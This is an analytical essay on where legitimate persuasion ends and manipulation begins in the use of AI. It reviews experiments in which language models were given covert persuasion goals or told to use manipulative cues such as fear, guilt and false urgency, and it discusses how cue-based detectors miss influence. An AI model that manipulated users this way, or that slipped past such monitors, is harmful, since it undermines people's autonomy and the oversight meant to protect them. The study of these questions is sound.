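# Where legitimate public persuasion ends and illicit value manipulation begins

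## The question and six test cases

Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does without force or threat. Governments, health agencies, advertisers and political campaigns practise it openly, and most people accept much of it as legitimate even when they dislike the message. Manipulation, on the usual view, is influence that works by evading or degrading a person's judgement. Drawing the line between the two is an old problem in ethics and advertising law. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one, because the companies that make AI models have to decide which large campaigns their customers may run.

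Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, in which 83% of campaign strategists and consultants regularly used AI at work. A monitoring system that treated AI persuasion as suspicious in itself would flag the ordinary work of most of the American campaign industry.

### Why a line is needed

Suppose a developer, the company that makes an AI model and sets the rules for its use, forbade its customers to change people's values at scale. A value change is a change in what a person cares about or thinks is right, rather than in what they believe is true. For example, a smoker's values change if they come to feel that smoking beside a child is shameful, but not if they only learn the odds of lung cancer. Anti-smoking campaigns try to change both beliefs and values, so the rule would apply to them.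 It would also apply to much of electoral politics, since parties ask voters to care more about borders or the climate as well as to learn facts about them.

The same would apply to advertising, although critics and defenders have argued for decades over how it affects people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The entry also cites Robert Arrington's reply that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips's evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

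Each legitimate campaign that such a rule stopped would be a false positive, and campaigners would not be the only people harmed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, says that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications of AI.

Now suppose the developer permits any persuasion the law permits. Where no law forbids slanted answers, an AI system could spend years shifting a population's values on the orders of its operator (whoever runs the system and gives it instructions) without malfunctioning or breaking the developer's rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists persuasion among the means by which AI may expand the influence of those who control it, including cases in which the technology behaves exactly as they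 intend. It also cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available corrections would fail.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers one possible explanation, which is that a regime could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones, and its values would then persist more easily too. The same reasoning applies to propaganda, because people in a ministry's press office can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, while an obedient model does none of this. These arguments are about what could happen, and nobody has yet observed an AI reshaping a population's values.

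Researchers have observed more modest effects. Bengio and colleagues tabulate experiments in which conversations with AI moved people's agreement on policy issues by 12 percentage points (76,977 participants) and cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points (2,190 participants, with the effect still present two months later). Outside the laboratory, as of February 2026, they found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread, or effective relative to what humans produce. The experiments measured beliefs, policy opinions and mistakes on tasks, so it is much less clear how far the same methods shift what people care about.

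### Six kinds of influence

The argument depends on distinguishing several related terms. Persuasion, as used here, is the broadest, and it covers one friend talking another into moving to Lisbon by whatever kind of talk works.

Rational persuasion works by giving a person reasons and evidence they can weigh and reject. A mechanic who shows a driver the worn brake pad and explains what it will do on a wet road is persuading rationally.

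Manipulation works by evading or degrading a person's judgement, as when a grown son tells his mother that a parent who loved him would lend him the money.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a seller winds back the odometer on a used car. Researchers often class it as a special case of manipulation, but someone can manipulate without deceiving, as the son does if he believes everything he says.

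Coercion is using force, or a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, to get someone to act. A landlord coerces a tenant by telling her to sign the new lease or find her belongings in the street. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options alone and corrupts the way the person chooses among them.

Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend towards one option while every option stays open. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level.

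Some authors count threats as "persuasion", while others reserve the word for rational argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, counting both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion but excluding coercion. The definitions above follow that paper.

Clear definitions of persuasion and manipulation do not settle which real acts fall under them. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice, since researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. The distinction is hard to apply partly because real persuaders mix their methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames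 the client about their body, and they concede that the theoretical distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

Other acts are hard to classify even when the persuader uses a single method. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, so a surgeon who gives only the first says nothing false and hides nothing the patient could not work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether this framing is manipulation. Philosophers have rival accounts of manipulation, based on bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and a significant minority doubt that any single definition exists.

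Very few people would accept a rule that classed all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation and treated all manipulation as wrong. Under that rule, it would be wrong for a job applicant to dress up for an interview, because a good suit worn that day is poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like.

### The test cases

The following six cases are fictional, and they differ in ways that show where the proposed criteria disagree. They leave some facts open, such as whether the shopping assistant labels the products it has been paid to favour, because a criterion's verdict may depend on them. In each case, the sponsor is the person or body on whose behalf the AI persuades, whether or not the audience knows it.

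1. *The vaccine chatbot.* A health agency runs a chatbot under its own name. Parents bring it their doubts about vaccines, and it answers them with the aim of getting more children vaccinated.
2. *The campaign texting agent.* A candidate's campaign sends an AI agent to text voters. The agent says that it is an AI, discusses the issues each voter raises, and scores how strongly the voter supports the candidate.
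3. *The sponsored shopping assistant.* An online retailer's AI assistant helps customers choose what to buy. It favours products whose makers pay.
4. *The ministry's false citizens.* A government ministry uses AI to run a large number of social media accounts in the names of citizens who do not exist. The invented citizens post only true facts.
5. *The family-size drama.* A state pays for a television drama, and its writers use AI to develop the plot and characters. They write it to change how many children viewers want.
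6. *The leaning assistant.* Tens of millions of people use the same AI assistant for homework, letters and advice. Its operator orders it to lean every answer slightly towards one moral outlook, and no sentence it writes is false.

Most of these cases resemble real ones. Public bodies already use chatbots to answer health questions. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to the US government's system and reported both correct and wrong answers. Such a chatbot may not be especially persuasive. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which a few minutes with a chatbot raised participants' intention to vaccinate against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Standard written public health materials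 did about equally well, and after 45 days, a larger share of those who had read them than of those who had used the chatbot intended to have their child vaccinated.

The campaign texting agent closely resembles agents already in use. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. Each exchange opens with a notice that the voter is talking to a chatbot, a disclosure most American states do not require. Convos.ai, which sells these agents, has its system rate each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign) and gives the client the score. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, about 400 of which led to a conversation. A consultant at another firm told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour.

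Paid placement has moved into conversations with AI shopping assistants. Walmart's and Amazon's assistants carry advertisements, and the grocery company Instacart has begun testing sponsored products in its own, according to Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply*. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* describes a Princeton University experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. In it, 2,012 people each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. Persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored title, to 61%. People may resist more when a bad choice has more serious consequences than it does with a book, as with a mortgage.

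The ministry's false citizens are a variant of an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. AI companies have caught such operations using their models but, as Bengio and colleagues report, found little evidence that people widely shared the output. Distribution may limit these operations more than writing does. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. Unlike the usual operator, the fictional ministry posts nothing untrue except the names on its accounts.

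The family-size drama needs no new technology; a ministry could have commissioned it decades ago. It is among the cases because it directly targets a value and because its audience expects to enjoy a story, not weigh a proposal.

The leaning assistant is the hardest case to compare with anything on record. Its audience would be small beside that of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which Bengio and colleagues put at 700 million people a week. Some of those people now ask it for help deciding how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) quotes Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who points out that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders can hardly know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.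 This suggests that users would have trouble noticing a lean, though it is not evidence that anyone has ordered one.

Two experiments tested something close to this case. In the first, which Bengio and colleagues tabulate, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from a biased AI writing aid. Their own views moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal of arguing for one side of a question and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Across all conditions combined, they found that the model could change what participants believed and did. But each participant discussed only one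 topic in one sitting. The leaning assistant applies a far smaller push to thousands of unrelated answers over years, and neither experiment shows whether such pushes add up.

AI persuasion may work less well in the world than in the laboratory, but two of the general reasons for thinking so look weak here. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, but this operator's audience comes to it. Competing viewpoints can limit the effect of any one source, but only for people who keep consulting other sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a speculative extreme, though one with a clear mechanism, in which the AI systems people use most almost entirely determine what they believe.

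The operator can argue that every assistant leans somewhere, because no one can answer a moral question from a neutral standpoint, so choosing the lean adds nothing objectionable. Defenders of nudges similarly argue that a cafeteria must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify deliberate influence. This leaves open whether the deliberate lean is wrong, and on what ground.

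### The proposed criteria

Six criteria recur in attempts to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. Five concern how the influence works or what the audience knows and agrees to, and the last concerns how the influence affects people. No single case depends on all six, so each criterion is tested on the cases where it determines the answer.

- *Bypassing of reasoning:* influence is illicit when it works around the person's judgement instead of through it.
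- *Truthfulness:* influence is illicit when it relies on falsehoods or, on a stricter version, on true statements that mislead.
- *Disclosure:* influence is illicit when the audience does not know who the sponsor is, that an AI is speaking, or that persuasion is intended, which are three separate things to be told.
- *Targeting:* influence is illicit when the sponsor uses data about the recipients in the wrong way to choose who receives which message or to adapt it to them.
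- *Consent:* influence is illicit when people have not agreed to it or, under what is here called the endorsement test, would not approve of the change in their values if someone told them how it came about.
- *Harm:* influence is illicit when it leaves people worse off, or is likely to.

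## Bypassing a person's reasoning

On this criterion, influence is manipulative when it works by bypassing a person's reasoning. This fits the ordinary distinction between persuading people and manipulating them. It would also suit a monitoring system, which could look for suspect techniques in a transcript without knowing who the sponsor was or whether anyone was harmed. But it is hard to define what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning.

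### What counts as going around

Taken literally, "bypassing a person's reasoning" covers only influence that works without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it were as effective as legend has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too narrow a definition of manipulation, because people still deliberate while someone nags them or makes them feel guilty, and most of us call those tactics manipulative. A looser reading covers any influence other than evidence and argument. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet would then count as manipulation, as would asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toys.

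Three writers have offered more exact accounts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the two originators of the nudge, counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This makes manipulation a matter of degree and allows a regulator to demand more reflection before someone takes out a mortgage than before they buy a chocolate bar. The definition leaves open how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough to identify what governments should regulate.

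The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make a person's beliefs, emotions or attention fail to meet the standards that apply to them. A belief fails if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that hardly matters to the choice. In 2025 he widened the account to include weak-willed choices, such as that of a parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone against her own better judgement, even though she believes nothing false.

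Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards apply. Suppose a campaigner frightens parents about a vaccine because he mistakenly believes it maims children. He manipulates them if manipulation only requires the fear to be unfounded, but not if he also has to know that it is unfounded.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) argues that the best criterion for manipulation is the persuader's indifference. A manipulator uses a method because it gets results, without caring whether it reveals any reason for the person to do what the manipulator wants. One of Klenk's examples is a digital health assistant that goes through a user's recent purchases and tells them to be ashamed of a meal they ordered. By his criterion, this is manipulative if the assistant's developers didn't care whether the shame pointed to a real reason to eat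 differently.

It is doubtful whether a language model cares about anything, so for AI the criterion has to apply to the operator's choices. A firm that trains a model solely on how far it moves users' opinions has built an indifferent persuader, even if most of what the model writes is sound argument.

Klenk points out that engineers who start from different definitions of manipulation will notice different things and build different systems. A detector based on Noggle's account needs the facts about the topic under discussion, while one based on Klenk's needs the operator's instructions.

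### Objections and replies

Moti Gorin argues that manipulators can use perfectly good reasons. Imagine a landlord who wants his tenants to vote against a tram line because the works would close his car park. He shows them an accurate study of tram noise, and they weigh it and decide to vote no. Had a rumour about crime tested better, he would have spread that instead. The objection then runs as follows:

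1. The tenants reason well from good evidence, so nothing has gone around their reasoning.
2. The landlord has manipulated them all the same.
3. Therefore manipulation does not require going around anyone's reasoning.

The first premise is hard to fault, so a defender of the criterion has to deny the second. They can say that the landlord is a cynic, but the tenants now believe what the evidence supports and have no complaint about how he treated them. This seems right for a single conversation. It is less convincing for a campaign of a hundred thousand conversations, because a persuader who is indifferent to reasons will eventually find an audience on whom something other than evidence works better. Such indifference may not wrong the tenants who heard good evidence, but it is a reason to be wary of what the persuader tells other audiences.

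The objection from emotion is that influence can aid reasoning without supplying evidence. Fear is the right response to a real epidemic, and someone who can recite the death rate without alarm has arguably not taken it in. A frightening but proportionate account of the disease can therefore help a person reason about it. Critics of emotional appeals argue that such appeals supply no evidence, that influence without evidence bypasses reasoning, and that emotional appeals therefore manipulate. The epidemic example shows the weakness of the second step.

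The obvious fix is to condemn only appeals to emotions that don't fit the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comes close to restating the problem, since the criterion was supposed to separate proper appeals to emotion from improper ones. The objection is fair, but it is more serious for disputes over values, which usually involve questions that statistics can't settle, such as whether eating meat deserves shame. It is less serious where statistics can settle the question, such as whether an epidemic deserves fear.

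Neil Levy objects to the common view that nudges bypass reasoning because they work through quick, automatic processes. He argues that such processes can be part of reasoning, and that many nudges work by giving people reasons. When an employer enrols staff in a pension by default, for example, a new employee can take the default as a recommendation from someone who has looked into pensions, and following such advice is sensible even if it takes no thought. The surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may be conveying a recommendation in the same way.

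But a recommendation is a good reason only if the person making it is trying to serve the listener. Customers may treat the first product that the sponsored shopping assistant names as its best advice, when the manufacturer has paid for that position. They are misled by the same quick trust that helps the new employee. Levy's point therefore defends only honest nudges, and nobody can tell which nudges are honest by looking at the mental process alone.

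These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the criterion, on which influence is manipulative when it makes people respond worse to the reasons they have. Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo have each defended a similar account. It accounts for manipulation through fear, guilt and misleading recommendations, none of which stops people from reasoning. Its main weakness is that people have several kinds of reasons, including self-interested and moral ones, and its defenders must specify which of them count. A charity appeal that plays on guilt may make someone respond worse to their reasons for saving money but better to their reasons for giving it.

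### Google DeepMind's test of eight techniques

If manipulation leaves traces in a message's wording, a detector could look for them. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is directly relevant because it measured both how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much people's views and actions changed.

The study consisted of nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. In the policy experiments, participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, for instance on whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance they first divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of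 arguing for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive in the other half.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had made up.

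The techniques were eight "manipulative cues", which the team chose after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- *Appeals to guilt:* making people feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by failing to act.
- *Appeals to fear:* exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
- *Othering and maligning:* setting an in-group against outsiders and blaming the outsiders unfairly.
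- *Doubt in one's environment:* undermining confidence in information from other people or from institutions such as the news media.
- *Doubt in one's perception:* undermining people's trust in their own memory, abilities or point of view.
- *False promises:* offering a reward that is very unlikely to materialise.
- *Social conformity pressure:* pressing people to fall in with the norms of a group.
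- *False urgency or scarcity:* pressing for a decision by stressing a deadline or a shortage.

A second language model, acting as judge, searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the first model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the first model had only the covert goal. The team did not score the finance and health conversations because it had validated the judge only on policy.

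The table shows the percentage of participants who changed their views, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. "Switched" means participants who began on the other side moved to the side the model or cards favoured. "Hardened" means participants who were neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its extreme.

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
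|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: hardened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: hardened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: hardened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy, both versions of the model changed more views than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Petitions followed the same pattern, with about 40% of participants signing after conversations with the version that used more cues, 39% after conversations with the other version and 34% after the cards. Donations did not differ significantly among the three groups. One version used cues in more than three times as many responses as the other but was not detectably more persuasive, although an experiment of this size could miss a difference of a few percentage points.

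The result does not hold in every domain. Instructions to use cues produced significantly more hardening in finance, and significantly more hardening and switching in health. No one knows how many cues those conversations contained, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible. The results also don't generalize well across countries, since participants in India differed from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons.

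Results varied by cue. Participants were less likely to move in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, two of the most familiar marks of manipulation, and more likely to when it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Cause and effect could also run in either direction, since the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

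The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how hard the examples were. It agreed with outside experts on 94.8% of clear examples. The team then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked people to label them. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on this set, and people confirmed only about seven in ten of the cues it reported. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with lay people was slightly worse than chance. Reviewers working with a detector would mostly see material like the harder set, because they see responses that software has already flagged.

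The definitions are part of the trouble. Fear counts as a cue only if the speaker exaggerates the danger, blame only if it is unfair, and a promise only if it is unlikely to come true. A judge therefore can't identify many of these techniques from the message alone, but also needs to know how dangerous the thing is, who is at fault and what will probably happen.

For these reasons, visible technique is a poor measure of influence. A sponsor with a political message could remove the cues and, on this evidence, lose little influence. The criterion could still be defended as a test for harm in the process, on the ground that gaslighting a voter is wrong whether or not it works. Cues may also be some evidence of the operator's intentions. In simulated conversations, where another model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit instruction, 22.3% under a covert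 goal alone, and 1.9% when the model had only to help the participant decide. A high rate of cues across thousands of conversations would be a good reason to inspect an operator's instructions, though a single flagged sentence proves very little.

### When the reasons are overwhelming

More than 90% of responses written under a covert goal alone contained none of the eight cues, yet those conversations still changed people's minds. This raises the opposite worry, that an AI might use no technique a detector could flag and still argue so effectively that hardly anyone could resist.

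*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers had instructed the AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to persuade by supplying information.

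The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later made a second attempt, after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives each group's effect, in percentage points, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

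| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual reliably beat the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

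Even so, just over half of the people who began opposed to the position did not come to support it after talking to the AI. The other 48% did, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months after the conversation. When participants were offered a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, whereas people who get an unexpected text from a campaign may not reply.

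Making an argument more persuasive does not by itself make it manipulative. A proof that there is no largest prime number leaves a careful reader no room to disagree, yet it persuades purely by reasoning. If manipulation were judged by success rates, better arguments would look more suspicious.

A better test is whether people would have rejected the argument if its reasons had been bad. In the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seem to have done little to filter out inaccurate claims, which is some cause for concern.

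Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more, and their data cannot distinguish among them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. How the criterion applies depends on which explanation is true. Someone who adds up considerations, or finds the one that matters to them, is reasoning, but someone who is impressed by the length of the list has hardly used the arguments, and the persuader could have filled the list with anything plausible.

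Two further findings bear on this but don't settle it. First, when the researchers limited one version of the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words that each arrived after about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. But the limit also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so participants had fewer reasons as well as more time to examine each one. Second, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the humans did, whereas attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster. This is only weak evidence against the idea that participants were merely overwhelmed, because the remaining effects are so small.

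The most defensible answer is that overwhelming influence becomes manipulation when it depends on people being unable to keep up. A barrister may give a jury forty good reasons over a week, with an opponent to answer them. If a listener hears the same forty reasons in fifteen minutes, with no opponent and no pause, they may have little to go on except the impression of a strong case. An operator who tells the model to pile up claims because volume persuades people, regardless of whether the claims are good, already meets Klenk's definition of manipulation. A developer could easily measure the length and speed of replies and detect such instructions, but none of these is among the eight cues.

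### The vaccine chatbot and the family-size drama

The vaccine chatbot looks like a clear pass because it gives parents evidence they can weigh. It may also frighten them within limits, such as by describing what measles can do to a baby, if it is honest about how often this happens. Telling a hesitant mother that she should be ashamed would be different, because a parent with an unanswered question has done nothing shameful.

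A detector trained on the eight cues might flag the chatbot anyway. The chatbot has to tell some parents that what they read online or heard from a friend is wrong, which comes close to the definition of casting doubt on a person's environment. It may also urge a parent to book this week because there is an outbreak nearby, or mention that most families at the school have vaccinated. Whether the urgency is false depends on the outbreak, which a reviewer could not verify from the transcript alone.

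The agency's aim of getting more children vaccinated raises the question of indifference, which a reviewer can test. Some vaccines contain a weakened live virus, and doctors generally avoid giving them to children with severely impaired immune systems. If a parent mentions such a condition, a chatbot built to track reasons will advise against the vaccine and send the family to a doctor. One built only to increase bookings may keep urging the parent to book. Both would give nearly every other parent the same sound answers, so a reviewer would have to try the exceptional case to tell them apart.

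The accounts differ much more on the family-size drama. Viewers know they are watching a story and can switch it off, so the drama doesn't literally bypass their reasoning. It would probably still count as manipulation under Sunstein's definition, as would a good deal of other fiction, because a story absorbs people without inviting them to deliberate about how many children to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on the emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all.

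Critics can use Noggle's account to object to some of what the drama might do. If every large family in it is happy and every childless character is lonely, viewers may form false beliefs about how such lives usually go, or overlook how much money and sleep parents give up. But it is hard to say what standard the new desire itself fails to meet, since no fact makes it a mistake to want three children instead of one. Defenders of the drama can add that imagining a life in detail is one of the few ways to find out whether one wants it, and that stories help people do this well.

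On Klenk's account, whether the drama is manipulative depends on how the ministry and its writers made it. It would be manipulative if they used AI to generate fifty plots, tested them on audiences, and kept whichever one most increased the number of children viewers wanted, without asking whether it showed them anything true about family life. The same script would not be manipulative if a playwright who believed in large families had written it to show people what she thought they were missing.

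## Truthfulness

Truthfulness is an attractive criterion because a reviewer can check a sentence against the facts without knowing anything about who wrote it, but can seldom find out why a ministry chose one plot over another. It also fits ordinary morality, since most people think it is wrong to lie to voters even in a good cause. But people disagree about how much honesty a persuader owes an audience.

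### Three standards of honesty

The loosest standard forbids false statements. A stricter one also forbids paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The strictest also requires a fair account of the other side.

Suppose a group opposed to contraception texts young women: "A study of 200,000 women found that this pill doubles the risk of a dangerous blood clot." Suppose too that the study exists, and that each year clots affect 1 woman in 10,000 without the pill and 2 in 10,000 with it. The text is true because the relative risk is 2, while the absolute increase is one extra clot a year for every 10,000 women who take the pill.

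The text contains no false statement, but many readers will conclude that the pill is far more dangerous than it is. They cannot correct that impression, because "doubles" would describe a rise from 10% to 20% equally well.

Including the two absolute figures would fix the paltering, but the text would still be one-sided. A fair account would also mention that pregnancy, which the pill prevents, raises the risk of clots more than the pill does, and would explain why women take the pill.

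Every message leaves something out, so a rule against paltering must specify which omissions count. The US Federal Trade Commission has a workable test for advertising. It treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to the purchase. The text about the pill would fail a similar test. To apply such a test, a reviewer needs to know how readers will interpret a message and what they are trying to decide, as well as whether its sentences are true.

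### Facts and falsehoods in two large experiments

A rule against falsehood would limit AI's influence only to the extent that AI persuades people by telling them falsehoods. Two studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025 suggest that this limit would be loose, at least in politics.

In their *Science* study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. As in the experiments with elite debaters, participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, which here lasted nine minutes on average. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values,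 or supply facts and evidence.

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the conditions.

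The researchers then had a language model with web access score 466,769 of these claims for accuracy. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above the midpoint of the scale, which is a lenient pass mark, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims passed, compared with 78% under a different instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, against 16.0%.

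The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones made the models more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the more likely explanation is that models make more errors when they are pushed to produce more facts. If so, an honest operator could remove the errors without losing most of the persuasive effect.

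*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and had been told to be respectful and stick to facts. The Canadian and Polish experiments were similar.

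The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of participants who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate, compared with participants who talked to the rival's chatbot. The last column shows how much less accurate the right-leaning candidate's chatbot was, on a 100-point scale.

| Election | Left-leaning candidate | Right-leaning candidate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris: 3.1 | Trump: 2.2 | 22.5 |
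| Canada, 2025 | Carney: 8.4 | Poilievre: 9.8 | 2.9 to 4.7 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 | Nawrocki: 6.3 | 6.3 |

These comparisons make each chatbot look more powerful than it was, because the rival's chatbot had pushed the comparison group the other way. Measured before and after the conversation, support rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney. Those gains are still larger than the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put at less than one point. They add that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how the results carry over to real campaigns.

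Facts mattered here too, though less consistently. The lower of the two Canadian gaps comes from chatbots that were free to cite facts, while the higher one also includes chatbots told to avoid them. Telling the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts cut its before-and-after effect from 7.2 points to 2.5, but the same instruction made no significant difference to the effect on voting for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

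The operators' instructions can't explain the American accuracy gap, because both chatbots were told to be factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know". Because the fact-checker was also a language model, Lin and colleagues asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to review its verdicts on 80 statements. On average, reviewers leaned towards agreement on all 80, though only slightly on some. The researchers also tested 12 other models, and pro-Trump claims were less accurate across those too.

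This complicates using false claims as a warning sign of manipulation. A detector that flagged campaigns above some rate of falsehood would catch more pro-Trump chatbots than pro-Harris ones, even if every operator had given the same honest instructions. The flags would be right about the claims but would provide little evidence of anyone's intentions. The pro-Trump chatbot's lower accuracy didn't give it an advantage either, since it moved slightly fewer votes.

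### When the conclusion itself is false

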